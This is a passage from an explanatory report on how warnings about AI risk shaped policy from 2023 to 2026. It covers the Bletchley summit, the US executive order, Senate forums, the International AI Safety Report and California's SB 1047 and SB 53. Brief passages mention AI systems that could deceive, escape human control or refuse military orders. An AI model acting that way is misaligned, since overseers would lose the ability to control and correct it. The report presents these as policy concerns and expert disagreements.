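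In the declaration, governments only stated a position. The AI Safety Institute went further because it had a budget and staff, but no company had to obey it. Sunak said that governments should not let companies mark "their own homework", yet the institute could examine models before release only when the companies gave it access.

Governments would probably have met to discuss AI without the warnings. *Governance fix?* (Ulnicane 2025) describes Bletchley as one of several early international initiatives on generative AI, along with reports by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development and the Hiroshima process of the G7, a group of wealthy democracies. The G7 leaders had started that process in May, before the extinction statement. The warnings more plausibly shaped the subject of the British summit, since the other two initiatives focused less on catastrophe.

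### The US executive order

Biden's executive order of 30 October was the clearest binding government response of 2023. It required companies to notify the government when they trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and to report the results of their safety tests. Companies that acquired very large computing clusters had to report those too. The order also directed agencies to work on civil rights, workers, privacy and the government's own use of AI.

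The order resembles parts of the pause letter. The signatories had asked governments to track highly capable systems and "large pools of computational capability", and the Future of Life Institute had suggested measuring a model's power by the computation used to train it. The order's definition of a dangerous model included one that could evade human control through deception. However, the order did not cite the letter, and other researchers and companies had been proposing similar rules. Seven companies had also promised the White House in July to test their models before release. The letter could plausibly have influenced some clauses, but the similarities don't show that it did.

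Bruce Reed, Biden's deputy chief of staff, gave the Associated Press a different account of what had impressed the president. He said Biden had seen fake images of himself and his dog, heard how software could clone a voice, and watched a *Mission: Impossible* film whose AI villain gave him plenty more to worry about. One adviser's recollection can't fully explain how a long document came about, but it suggests that Biden learned about the danger partly through demonstrations and fiction. His staff, who negotiated the details, may have relied much more on experts.

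### Did the warnings serve the AI companies?

Some critics objected that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. They also suspected that AI companies encouraged such talk because it made their products seem powerful and helped the companies influence the rules.

Kayser-Bril contrasts the AI companies with the tobacco industry. In December 1953, tobacco executives met at a New York hotel and decided to answer evidence of harm by asking for more research. He argues that AI executives instead played up the danger, and points out that executives such as Musk called for a pause but did not themselves stop. In *Regulating Generative AI Threats and Social Commons in the Public Interest* (Cheung, 2024), the critic Meredith Whittaker similarly asks why developers don't pause if they are able to and believe the technology could be so harmful.

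Some of Kayser-Bril's evidence does not hold up. He claims that US documents from 2016 left out societal collapse, but the National Science and Technology Council discussed extinction that year. He also criticises von der Leyen for praising voluntary rules just after quoting the extinction statement. But in the speech she first called for the AI Act to be adopted quickly, and she wanted companies to follow its principles voluntarily until it came into force.

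Altman's conduct supports the charge better. Eight days after he asked the Senate for regulation, he said in London that OpenAI might stop operating in Europe if it could not comply with the AI Act. He withdrew the remark within days. He was asking for a new licensing agency while objecting to a law that legislators were about to finish, although an executive can sincerely want one kind of rule and oppose another.

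Defenders of the warnings reply that many signatories had no AI products to sell. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists philosophers, legal scholars, economists and pandemic scientists alongside the company leaders. Hinton had left his employer before he signed, and Bengio worked at a university. Knowing the companies' interests also doesn't show whether the danger is real, since a firm may profit from a true warning as well as a false one.

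Whittaker's question also has an answer that doesn't assume bad faith. A company that pauses alone may just lose its lead to a competitor, which is why the pause letter asked all key actors to stop together. Altman had reasoned similarly before he helped found OpenAI. This reasoning makes the behaviour understandable, but it is also convenient for someone who wants to build the technology.

The charge fits the extinction statement much better than the pause letter. Altman signed the statement, which committed him to nothing, but not the letter, whose proposed six-month halt would have cost OpenAI a great deal. Governments then quoted the statement and mostly ignored the letter's main demand. This pattern would suit companies that wanted a reputation for responsibility without new costs, but a simpler explanation is also available, since politicians too prefer endorsing a priority to stopping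 an industry.

### Little sign of lasting public interest

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) found little strong evidence that the warnings made AI a major public concern. If they had, they could have influenced governments through voters. Public searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low through the pause letter, the extinction statement and the Bletchley summit. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until late August 2025, when they rose after news stories about people who had killed themselves following conversations with chatbots.

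The researchers also surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries in June 2025. Respondents ranked AI below war, climate change, unemployment and several other problems. Around 60 per cent of people in various polls said they were worried about losing control of AI, and that share had held steady. In a separate test with 1,063 respondents, messages about existential risk performed worst in every demographic group, while those about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people.

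Search data are a crude measure, because someone who reads a front-page story about extinction doesn't need to search for it. The researchers also do campaign and policy work, so they have a practical interest in finding out which message works. But their results agree with the experiment by King and colleagues, in which the effect of news articles on public discussion faded within a week.

If public interest stayed low, voters' demands are unlikely to explain what governments did in 2023. Trippenbach and colleagues cite research finding that elites and institutions mostly determine policy on issues the public does not rank highly. The British case fits this finding, since Sunak heard directly from company heads and quoted experts. Politicians may still have believed that the front pages reflected public fear. Either way, low public demand for a policy would leave it with few defenders among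 voters when the government changed.

### What happened to the policies

Donald Trump revoked Biden's executive order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office and less than 15 months after Biden signed it. The 2024 Republican platform had promised the repeal and accused the order of hindering innovation. Because Biden had acted without Congress, Trump did not need a vote to revoke the order, whereas European leaders who wanted to weaken the AI Act had to change a law.

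The revocation is hard to reconcile with the argument by Bareis and colleagues that Vance's ties to technology investors helped move existential risk to the centre of US policymaking. They also describe Musk's alliance with Trump as perhaps the most striking meeting of existential-risk thinking and political power. Musk had access to the president, but the administration he supported began by removing the main federal rule that required companies to report on their most powerful models.

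France hosted the next full summit in February 2025 and, as RUSI notes, renamed it the AI Action Summit. Its organisers gave more attention to investment, jobs and public uses of AI. Vance argued against a focus on safety in his speech there, and neither the United States nor Britain signed the final declaration. One of Britain's objections was that the text did not sufficiently address national security.

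Days later the British government, now under the Labour Party, renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Sunak had promised in 2023 that the institute would examine everything from bias and misinformation to the most extreme risks. The new government said the institute would no longer focus on bias and would concentrate on serious dangers such as chemical weapons and cyber-attacks. Britain therefore kept the concerns of 2023 that could be described as national security risks, and dropped some of the social harms that critics had wanted it to put first.

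The Biden administration announced the US AI Safety Institute during the Bletchley summit. In June 2025, the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, keeping its work on cyber and biological risks but presenting that work as a service to industry.

AI systems were much more capable in early 2025 than when the pause letter appeared, and many of the same experts were still warning about them, but this was evidently not enough to keep catastrophic risk at the top of governments' agendas. New leaders had taken office in Washington and London, and the success of the Chinese company DeepSeek in January had made competition with China seem more urgent.

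In July 2026, almost three years after Sunak quoted the extinction statement, Ahmed (2026) reported a call in London for superintelligent AI "to be formally recognized as a national and global security threat".

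## Expert deliberation behind closed doors and in published form

In the autumn of 2023, while European and British leaders were quoting the extinction statement, US senators invited AI experts to discussions closed to reporters. Bengio was about to lead an international report that would publish its experts' disagreements. Both projects raise the question of whether outsiders should see the deliberation itself or only its result. At Asilomar, an intermediate case, journalists could listen but not publish until the scientists had finished.

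LegBranch's *Is Too Much Transparency Crippling Congressional Deal-Making?* (2016) reports one speaker's view that the public deserves "transparency in rationale" but not necessarily in process. Transparency in rationale means officials explain why they decided as they did, while transparency in process means outsiders can follow what each participant said along the way.

### How an audience changes an argument

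Immanuel Kant wrote in 1795 that an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if the principle behind it is incompatible with publicity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005) explains that this test applies to principles, so a secret action can still pass it. Police who announced the date of an operation against the mafia would ruin it, but that doesn't make the operation unjust. A committee could likewise meet in private under a rule it was willing to defend in public. The philosopher David Luban argues that officials are most likely to choose policies that could withstand publicity if they expect to face it.

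*On Secrecy* (Tian, 2025) summarises the political theorist Simone Chambers's 2004 account of how an audience affects the quality of arguments. People who deliberate in private may rely on private reason, meaning arguments from special interests or sectarian values that would not persuade everyone the decision affects. An audience pushes them towards public reason, which appeals to grounds everyone affected could accept. But under intense media attention and electoral pressure, public reason can decay into what Chambers calls plebiscitory reason, which still sounds like a justification addressed to the public but is simplified, emotional and meant to please.

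An AI executive might tell a closed meeting that compulsory tests would make the company lose its lead. In an open meeting, the executive would have to explain why the tests would be bad for the country. On live television, the executive might reduce that explanation to a line about beating China.

Chambers did not conclude that either closed or public deliberation is always better. She wanted closed bodies to include people with varied views, so that no narrow group's private reasons could dominate, and she wanted public speech judged by the content of its arguments. She also told IVN for its article *Is Open Government a Barrier to Legislative Action?* that people who deliberate behind closed doors must be ready to give reasons for doing so.

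Jon Elster, another political theorist, described a similar trade-off. In his view, secrecy encourages bargaining, while publicity encourages argument because speakers have to present their demands as good for everyone, even when they don't mean it. But publicity also makes it harder to back down, so he thought a good process needed some secrecy and some publicity.

David Stasavage's *Polarization and Publicity* (2007) formally models the problem of backing down. In the model, a representative has private information about which policy would work, and voters are unsure whether the representative shares their aims. Voters may take a public argument for a policy they initially dislike as a sign of disloyalty, so the representative has a reason to ignore the private information and repeat what voters already believe. Representatives on the other side face the same pressure, so nobody learns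 much from the debate and opinion stays polarised. A closed meeting removes this pressure, but it also removes a check on representatives whose aims do differ from their voters'.

AI experts do not answer to voters, but they could lose the support of employers, funders or allies by changing their positions in public. A researcher known for warning about extinction might therefore be reluctant to concede publicly that a particular danger looks smaller than it did, and a well-known sceptic might be just as reluctant to concede that it looks larger. Stasavage's model does not show how strong this pressure is among scientists, who can also gain respect by changing their minds.

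Brian Kogelmann's *Secret Government* (2021) makes a case for secrecy based on political equality. According to Tian, Kogelmann argues that open votes and debates mostly help organised groups, which have the money and staff to follow what legislators do. The National Rifle Association, for example, grades legislators on gun control, so its members know more about voting records than ordinary constituents do. Secret deliberation would prevent such groups from checking whether legislators had kept their promises. Kogelmann supports it only with outside accountability and careful selection of the participants.

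Research on legislatures gives some support to closed-door deliberation. Boston University's *Could More Backroom Deal Making Save Congress* quotes a political science task force that called the evidence for the benefits of closed-door talks "incontrovertible". After a 1976 law opened congressional committee meetings, most senators in a 1982 study named open meetings as the biggest obstacle to negotiation. Later studies found that European Union negotiators compromised more readily on controversial papers in private. Ash, Morelli and Van Weelden (2017), in *Elections and Divisiveness*, found that more transparency can lead members of the US House to give more divisive speeches.

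"Incontrovertible" is too strong a word for this evidence. Senators who dislike scrutiny have a reason to blame it, and a compromise that is easy to reach can still be bad for people who took no part in the negotiations. Brookings' *The Limits of Legislative Transparency*, by a co-author of the task force's chapter on Congress, more cautiously argues that transparency is desirable in some ways but directly hinders deal-making.

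### Why advisory bodies hide their disputes

Expert committees usually want officials to accept their advice, which gives them another reason to keep their arguments private. In *Science on Stage* (2000), the sociologist Stephen Hilgartner studied reports on diet and health by the US National Academy of Sciences and compared their production to theatre. The public sees a distinguished panel speak with one voice, while the drafts, quarrels and reviewers' objections stay backstage. Hilgartner argues that this control over what the public sees helps give the advice its authority.

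In one of his cases, that control failed. In 1985 a panel revising the recommended intakes of vitamins and minerals could not agree with the Academy's reviewers, and the Academy's president declined to publish its report. The dispute reached the press anyway. Readers learned that experts disagreed and that the Academy had stopped a report, but they had no finished document explaining the disagreement.

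AI experts would now struggle to copy the Academy's usual method. Anyone who has read about Hinton and LeCun knows that leading researchers disagree, so a report that presented a single view on extinction would make readers wonder whom the organisers had left out. A committee might still gain authority by hiding smaller disagreements that few outsiders have heard of, such as how to word a finding on cyber-attacks.

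### The central bankers who learned they were on record

A disclosure at the Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC), which sets US interest rates, gave researchers a rare chance to measure how publicity affects expert deliberation. The committee's staff had taped its meetings since the 1970s to help them write the minutes, and members believed that the staff then erased the tapes. In October 1993, when Representative Henry Gonzalez was pressing the central bank to be more open, most members learned that the staff had also kept typed transcripts. The committee soon agreed to release the old transcripts after a five-year delay, and members could expect the same for future meetings.

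Alan Greenspan, chairman of the Federal Open Market Committee, warned Congress that members would not voice half-formed but valuable ideas if they expected their words to be published. He feared that the record would become "a sterile set of bland pronouncements".

*Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC* (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2018) tested this prediction by comparing word-for-word transcripts of meetings at which members thought no outsider would ever read their words with transcripts of later meetings at which the same people knew outsiders would. The main comparison covers the four years on each side of the change and the 19 members serving at the time.

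Theory predicts two opposed effects. A discipline effect should make members prepare better, because outsiders can see who did the work. A conformity effect should make members who are unsure of their judgement stay close to the group, because a lone mistake looks worse than a shared one. Hansen and colleagues looked for the two effects in different parts of the meeting. Members first described the state of the economy, using material they had gathered over several weeks. They then discussed interest rates, after Greenspan had announced what he wanted. Preparation should matter more in the economic discussion, and the temptation to agree should be stronger in the discussion of rates.

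In the discussion of interest rates, members on average made about 16 per cent fewer separate statements, asked fewer questions, spoke at greater length and used more numbers. The meeting became less like a conversation and more like a series of prepared speeches, much as Greenspan had feared.

However, these averages can't isolate the effect of publicity. The economy was changing, and so was the way economists talked about it. After 1993 the staff also began to edit the transcripts lightly, which may have removed short interruptions. Hansen and colleagues therefore compared newcomers with veterans. Outsiders already knew what to think of a member who had spent 30 years in the central bank, so publication should affect a newcomer's reputation, and behaviour, more. In simplified notation, their equation is:

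y(i,t) = a(i) + d(t) + h × E(i,t) + f × T(t) × E(i,t) + error

Here y measures how member i spoke at meeting t, for example by counting the numbers the member used. The term a(i) captures each member's usual habits, and d(t) captures anything that affected everyone at that meeting, such as a recession. E is the member's years of experience in the central bank, and T is 1 after the change and 0 before it. The important term, f, shows whether the difference between newcomers and veterans changed once they expected publication.

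For numbers used in the economic discussion, f was −0.21. A member with 20 years less experience than a colleague therefore increased their use of numbers by about 4.2 more than the colleague did, which is roughly half the average of 8.3 before the change. Newcomers also raised a wider range of topics than before, relative to veterans, which suggests they were doing more research between meetings.

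In the discussion of interest rates, newcomers cut back their statements and questions more than veterans did, and they kept to fewer topics. Judging by a computer model of the language that usually accompanied dissent, they had also become less likely to disagree with Greenspan. The researchers found both of the effects they had predicted, in the parts of the meeting where they expected them.

Hansen and colleagues tested which effect was stronger by measuring influence with a method similar to the one search engines use to rank web pages. A member counted as influential if colleagues later took up topics the member had raised, especially if those colleagues were influential themselves. After the change, newcomers gained influence relative to veterans, including over what Greenspan talked about at the next meeting. The researchers concluded that better preparation had outweighed the loss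 of candour.

That conclusion is less secure than the finding that both effects exist. People may take up a colleague's topic because it is easy to discuss or because the colleague now presents it with more figures, and neither means the committee made better decisions. Hansen and colleagues say that their findings don't show that monetary policy improved. The evidence for conformity also has a weak point. An earlier study by Ellen Meade and Stasavage, using records of spoken dissent that Meade had coded by hand, found that members disagreed with the chairman less after 1993. When Hansen and colleagues applied their comparison of newcomers and veterans to those records, the effect was in the same direction but was not statistically significant.

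Other checks support the design. When the researchers treated 1990 as the date of the change, they found almost no effects. Most of the results also held when they excluded four members who had learned of the transcripts earlier in 1993.

The central bankers' experience applies only partly to AI experts. FOMC members had to reach a decision eight times a year, and they knew that nobody would read their words for five years. An expert who contradicts a colleague at a televised hearing faces reactions the same evening, so the reputational pressure should be much stronger. It may also encourage some experts to exaggerate disagreement, since economic theory suggests that people confident of their own expertise sometimes overstate their differences from the group to look clever. A junior researcher on a public AI panel might therefore agree too readily, while a famous one might take a more extreme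 position than in private.

Hansen and colleagues cite the Bank of England as an example of how to get the benefits of both private and published deliberation. Its interest-rate committee argues freely on the first day of its meeting and reads prepared statements on the second. In 2015, the bank decided to publish transcripts of only the second day, with an eight-year delay.

### The Senate's AI Insight Forums

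Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, held nine AI Insight Forums between September and December 2023 with the Democrat Martin Heinrich and the Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young. Reporters could not attend, but the organisers released the guests' names and many of their written statements.

The first forum, on 13 September, brought together Musk, Altman, Gates, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and the heads of Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. Labour leaders, civil rights advocates, AI researchers and more than 60 senators also attended. Schumer told reporters afterwards that he had asked whether the government needed to play a role in regulating AI, and that every guest had raised a hand.

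The question was so broad that a show of hands hid important disagreements. Someone who wanted a licensing agency and someone who wanted a few technical standards could both say yes, so senators could report a consensus without saying which policies it supported. The extinction statement hid disagreements in a similar way.

Some of the disagreement still leaked to the press. Tristan Harris of the Center for Humane Technology reportedly said his organisation had got dangerous biological information out of one of Meta's freely available models, and Zuckerberg reportedly answered that people could find such information online. This was a substantive dispute about whether companies should release their models openly, but the public got only a few second-hand lines and could not judge how well either man had supported his claim.

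Some senators objected to both the secrecy and the guest list. Elizabeth Warren complained that billionaires were lobbying behind closed doors and that senators could not question them aloud. Josh Hawley, a Republican, refused to attend what he called a giant cocktail party for big technology companies. Their complaint weakens the usual argument that closed meetings allow candid discussion, because such discussion requires people to challenge each other, and at the first forum the senators mainly listened.

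Kogelmann's argument doesn't fit the forums well either. He wants secrecy so that powerful groups can't watch legislators, but at the first forum the heads of the most powerful companies were in the room and voters could not watch.

The later forums were smaller and more varied, and more than 150 experts took part in the series. The eighth, on 6 December, covered alignment and "doomsday scenarios". Its guests included Bengio, Russell and the head of MIRI, but also Andrew Ng, a prominent computer scientist who thinks fears of extinction are unfounded. This mix comes closer to the diversity Chambers wanted in a closed body. By reading the written statements, a senator could have compared both sides at greater length than by watching a television debate.

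The four senators published their conclusions on 15 May 2024 in *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence*, usually known as the roadmap. Their most definite request was for the government to work up to spending at least $32 billion a year on non-defence AI research. They also supported a federal privacy law and asked committees to consider measures on jobs, elections, copyright and intimate deepfakes. On the most serious risks, they asked committees to work out when the law should require AI models to be tested before release, but did not propose such a requirement themselves.

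The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, and other organisations answered the roadmap with a "shadow report" in which they accused the senators of putting the industry's interests first. The emphasis on spending gives the charge some support. But closed meetings alone don't explain the roadmap's caution about regulation. The senators came from both parties and wanted a text that all four could sign, and research funding is easier to agree on than regulation. The National Science and Technology Council had also supported research more firmly than rules in 2016, after a process with public workshops and open comments.

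The roadmap stated a position and made suggestions to committees, but it was not a formal proposal. On the day it came out, the Senate Rules Committee approved three bills on AI in elections, but none became law. Congress passed no general law on AI safety before its term ended in January 2025, when the Republicans took control of the Senate. The annual defence bills included some smaller AI provisions.

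The most notable later law on a subject in the roadmap is the Take It Down Act of May 2025, which made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated images. Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar had introduced it in June 2024. Teenage victims campaigned for it in public, and Melania Trump supported it. The victims' stories explain its passage more easily than anything experts said at the forums, and few politicians would defend the harm it addresses.

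The forums may have taught senators a good deal. More than half the Senate attended the first one, and staff met experts they could call later. But the forums were closed, and the roadmap the senators published made recommendations without explaining how they had weighed the competing arguments, so outsiders can't tell whether the discussion changed anyone's position.

### The International AI Safety Report

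The International AI Safety Report grew out of the Bletchley summit. Bengio chairs it, and the British government provides its secretariat. An interim version came out in May 2024, the first full edition in January 2025 and the second in February 2026.

Ninety-six experts contributed to the first full edition. Groups of writers drafted the chapters, and senior advisers and outside reviewers commented on them, as did a panel nominated by 30 countries, the European Union, the United Nations and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development. The writers kept control of the content. At the IPCC, the climate panel that Sunak had offered as a model, governments instead approve the summary for policymakers line by line. The AI report makes no policy recommendations, so its contributors did not have to agree on what governments should do.

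Most of the dissent appears in the text itself. The 2025 edition reports broad agreement that the AI systems of the time could not escape human control, but disagreement about whether later systems might do so within several years. Some experts considered this implausible, some considered it likely, and others thought it had a modest chance but deserved attention because the consequences would be so severe. The report likewise says that future progress could be slow, rapid or extremely rapid.

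This format can include a researcher who puts the chance of catastrophe at 5 per cent, whom a two-sided debate would leave out. It also separates questions on which experts agree from those on which they disagree, which makes it harder for an official to use the dispute over extinction as a reason to doubt the evidence on AI-generated fraud. But the report seldom specifies how many experts hold each view or who they are, so a reader can't tell whether "some experts" means half the field or a handful of people. This leaves the problem of false balance partly unsolved.

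The public also does not see the arguments that produced the wording, which the writers settle "backstage", in Hilgartner's terms. They then publish their reasons and evidence, along with what they could not agree on. This arrangement resembles the Bank of England's, and the FOMC study gives some reason to favour it, because contributors can test half-formed ideas in private but must prepare arguments that will hold up once published. Nobody has tested whether it works this way for the AI report.

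Governments have mostly responded with attention and stated positions. Ministers welcomed the interim version at the Seoul summit in May 2024, and Britain published the first full edition shortly before the Paris summit. The United States declined to back the 2026 edition. The change of administration explains this better than disagreement among the experts, which had not grown.

A direct effect on law is harder to find. The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024, before the first full edition of the report appeared. The clearest link to legislation is in California, where an expert working group cited the report in its 2025 advice on frontier AI. Such a report may influence policy mostly indirectly, as a source that other advisers can cite instead of surveying thousands of papers themselves. That influence would depend on publication, since a senator's staff can look up a paragraph of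 the report two years later but not what Zuckerberg said to Harris.

The report's neutrality may also limit its effect. Its first full edition describes an "evidence dilemma", in which governments that act early may choose unnecessary or ineffective measures, while those that wait for stronger evidence may act too late. Because the report leaves the choice to politicians, an official who wants compulsory tests and one who wants to wait can both quote it accurately to support their positions.

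### A roundtable in the House, April 2026

In April 2026, a subcommittee of the House Oversight Committee held an informal roundtable on "Artificial Intelligence and American Power", to which it invited AI executives, academics and policy specialists. According to the Associated Press, Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, asked whether anyone on the panel believed "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction".

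Robert Atkinson, the founder of a technology think tank, replied that he did not think AI would kill us. He also said the federal government should seriously fund AI safety research because people needed to know much more about how the models work. Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official at the AI Policy Network, warned that the country could lose its competitive edge if Congress failed to act on national security concerns. Spencer Overton, a law professor, told the members that constituents expected them, not companies, to provide protection.

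In the exchange, a legislator heard that someone can reject warnings of extinction and still want safety research. Members also asked about government data in chatbots, pornographic deepfakes, AI systems that might refuse military orders, and AI's energy use. Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican, asked how congressional districts could attract AI firms. With so many subjects in one meeting, the experts had little chance to examine any disagreement in depth.

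Members of both parties voiced fears about AI, which doesn't fit the expectation that open meetings make politicians more divisive. But one meeting is very little evidence, and voters did not yet expect a party line on AI safety. The experts may not have prompted the concern either. Anthropic had recently announced that it was restricting access to its Mythos model because the model could apparently break into major institutions, and many members raised this themselves.

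Maxwell Frost of Florida, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, was already worried that AI would outpace lawmakers. He told the panel that he did not trust Congress to put sensible safeguards in place.

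## California's fight over AI safety law, 2024 to 2026

While Congress passed no general law on AI safety, California came close to adopting one in 2024 and adopted a weaker one a year later. Prominent AI researchers argued in the press over the first bill, SB 1047, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. He then asked a group of academics for advice, and in September 2025 he signed SB 53, which drew on their report. Both bills were written by State Senator Scott Wiener and went to the same governor, which makes them easier to compare than events in different countries, but SB 53 required much less of AI companies.

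### What SB 1047 required

Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It covered AI models that took 10²⁶ computing operations and more than $100 million to train. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), a developer would have needed three things before training such a model: cybersecurity protections, a way to shut the model down completely, and reasonable measures against critical harm. Before releasing the model, the developer would have had to assess whether it could cause such harm, and could not have released it if the risk was unreasonable. An outside auditor would have checked compliance, and a new state board would have set auditing standards and updated the list of covered models.

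If a model caused deaths, injuries or damage, its developer could face a penalty of up to 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used to train it, or up to 30 per cent for a repeat offence. For a model trained with $100 million of computing power, the maximum penalties were $10 million and $30 million.

The 2023 pause letter had also called for outside checks, liability for harm and a new regulator. Wiener's bill formally proposed similar measures, though he could have found these ideas in many other places.

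### Researchers argue over the bill

Critics predicted that SB 1047 would concentrate AI in a few rich companies, hold back start-ups and let China take the lead. Andrew Ng told Fortune (2024) that some proposals for regulating AI were sensible but this one was not. Yann LeCun also opposed the bill and argued that governments should regulate the uses of AI rather than research. NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024) similarly objected that the bill "regulates model development instead of misuse".

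Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist often called the "godmother of AI", became the critic whom politicians quoted most visibly. Li (2024) made her case in a Fortune opinion article on 6 August. heise online's *Godmother of AI worries about Californian AI law* summarises two of her arguments. One is that the bill would hold developers responsible for other people's misuse of their models, which no developer can fully foresee. The other is that the shutdown requirement would discourage companies from sharing models openly, since a company can't switch off copies that others have downloaded. Reason's *California Lawmakers Face Backlash Over Doomsday-Driven AI Bill* quotes her warning that this would cripple academic research, which relies on open models.

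The bill's best-known supporters answered the next day. In *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) described SB 1047 as the "bare minimum" for effective regulation. They noted that it created no licensing system and did not require companies to get permission before training a model. The four professors, who included Lawrence Lessig of Harvard Law School, addressed the letter to Newsom and legislative leaders. They also gave it exclusively to TIME, so they wanted the public to see it too. On 15 August Bengio (2024) replied to Li by name in Fortune and called the bill a light and measured first step.

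In September, employees of leading AI companies signed a statement supporting the bill, according to Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024). They believed that the most powerful models might soon make it easier to obtain biological weapons or attack critical infrastructure, and that companies could feasibly test for these dangers. OpenAI, where some of the researchers most worried about AI had worked, opposed the bill.

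This dispute was more specific than the Munk Debate, which was about whether AI threatened human existence at all. Li thought the bill was well intended and Ng accepted that some regulation made sense, so neither had to claim that AI was harmless. They disagreed with the bill's supporters partly about what its text would do. Amendments limited key requirements to models "controlled by the developer" (Carnegie Endowment, 2024), and by the time Newsom received the bill, companies had to be able to turn off only the models they directly controlled (Los Angeles Times, *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley*, 2024). This answered much of Li's objection about shutdowns but less of her objection about liability, because a customer can misuse a model that the company still controls.

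Li's argument quickly reached national politicians. Eight members of Congress urged Newsom to veto the bill, and Fortune (2024) reported that Nancy Pelosi, the former speaker of the House, joined them and called it "well-intentioned but ill informed". Lovely writes in *With Newsom’s Veto, Big Tech Beats Democracy* that both the congressional letter and Pelosi's statement prominently cited Li's article. This is unusually direct evidence that politicians drew on an expert's public argument when stating their positions, although they may have already opposed the bill and used Li's article as a respectable reason. On 19 August the House Science Committee Democrats (2024) acknowledged that new amendments had improved the bill, but still saw substantial problems with its basic design.

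### The veto and its explanations

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) named no researcher but used arguments from both sides. Like the bill's critics, he worried about curtailing innovation. Like them, he also wanted the law to consider where people used an AI system, rather than apply strict standards to everything a large model did. He also objected that small, specialised models might be as dangerous as the expensive ones the bill covered, so the bill could give the public a "false sense of security".

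He agreed with the bill's supporters that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. He wrote that safety protocols "must be adopted" and disagreed with people who saw no problem to solve. He also rejected part of the business lobby's case. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) had told him that the bill would duplicate federal efforts, but he thought California might well need its own rules if Congress did not act.

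Newsom's message did not mention Li's most specific arguments, which were about open models and the unfairness of holding developers liable for other people's misuse. Her article may have influenced him through the politicians who cited it, but his stated reasons are closer to those of critics who wanted to regulate how AI is used.

Lobbying is another explanation. Fortune (2024) described a tech industry effort to defeat the bill, and federal politicians from Newsom's own party were also urging him to reject it. This pressure is hard to separate from the expert dispute. The day after Li's article appeared, the California Chamber of Commerce repeated her warning in *‘Godmother of AI’ Warns SB 1047 AI Bill Restricts Innovation*. Companies would have lobbied even if every researcher had supported the bill, but they could not have cited a well-known Stanford professor who opposed it.

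Li also had a commercial interest, since her start-up, World Labs, had raised $230 million. Lovely complains that neither Fortune nor the politicians mentioned this when they publicised her view, although Fortune reported it after the veto. Legislators who treated her as an independent academic were missing relevant information, though her interest doesn't make her arguments wrong.

### The governor's working group

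On the day of the veto, Newsom announced that Li would help lead a group of experts to advise on future rules. The other two leaders were Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court who headed the Carnegie Endowment, and Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at the University of California, Berkeley. Li's part in the public dispute may have helped her get the role, but she also co-directed Stanford's main AI institute, which would have made her an obvious choice anyway.

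The group published a draft on 18 March 2025. Its 24 reviewers included Yoshua Bengio and Lessig, who had supported SB 1047, and Ion Stoica, a Berkeley computer scientist who had opposed it. The group also invited public comments through an online form and received more than 60. Academia, industry and civil society each contributed at least a quarter of them. Some organisations published their own comments, such as the AI Alliance's *Feedback on the Draft Report by Joint California Policy Working Group*, but the group's summary of all the comments did not say who had made which argument.

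The final version of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) appeared on 17 June. It acknowledged that experts disagreed about how likely severe harm was, and took no position on any bill. It quoted the "evidence dilemma" from the International AI Safety Report and proposed to resolve it partly through policies that produce evidence. If companies have to disclose their safety practices and test results, lawmakers can find out whether stricter rules are necessary, so people who disagree about the danger can all support disclosure.

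Commenters disagreed about whether a law should use the amount of computation used in training to determine which models it covers. Some considered this necessary, and others wanted the group to reject it more firmly. In response to the comments and new developments, the group strengthened its warning against relying on computation alone. It also added a discussion of how free-speech law limits compulsory disclosure and several paragraphs of new evidence about risks.

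That new evidence confounds any comparison of the two bills. Between the veto and the final report, OpenAI released a model that outperformed 94 per cent of expert virologists on a test of their field, and Anthropic added safeguards to its Claude Opus 4 model because it could not rule out that the model needed them. Reading about these developments might have made the governor more willing to sign a safety law, regardless of who wrote the report.

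### SB 53 compared with the advice and the earlier bill

The table compares SB 53 with SB 1047 and the working group's advice.

| Subject | SB 1047 (vetoed) | Working group's advice | SB 53 (signed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which developers the rules cover | Those training models with 10²⁶ operations at a cost above $100 million | Avoid general thresholds based on company size, and don't use computation alone | Those training models with more than 10²⁶ operations, with the fullest duties for companies earning over $500 million a year |
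| Safety | Take required precautions, and don't release a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Disclose risks, safety practices and testing | Publish a safety framework, follow it, and report on each new model |
| Outside checks | Compulsory independent audits | Third-party assessment is "essential" | Describe any use of outside evaluators, with no compulsory audit |
| Whistleblowers | Protect employees who report violations | Consider protecting contractors and covering dangers that break no law | Protect certain safety employees, including when they report serious dangers, but not contractors |
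| Keeping the rules current | A new board could change which models are covered | Allow both the numbers and the measures to change | A state department makes yearly recommendations to the legislature |

SB 53 followed the advice most closely on disclosure and incident reporting. Bommasani and colleagues wanted developers to report serious incidents and users to be able to report them voluntarily. Under SB 53, developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and members of the public can report one too. The group had recommended starting with a narrow definition of an incident, so that important reports would not get lost among too many others. The law's definition is narrow. The theft of a model, for example, counts only if it leads to death or injury, or contributes to another harm listed in the law.

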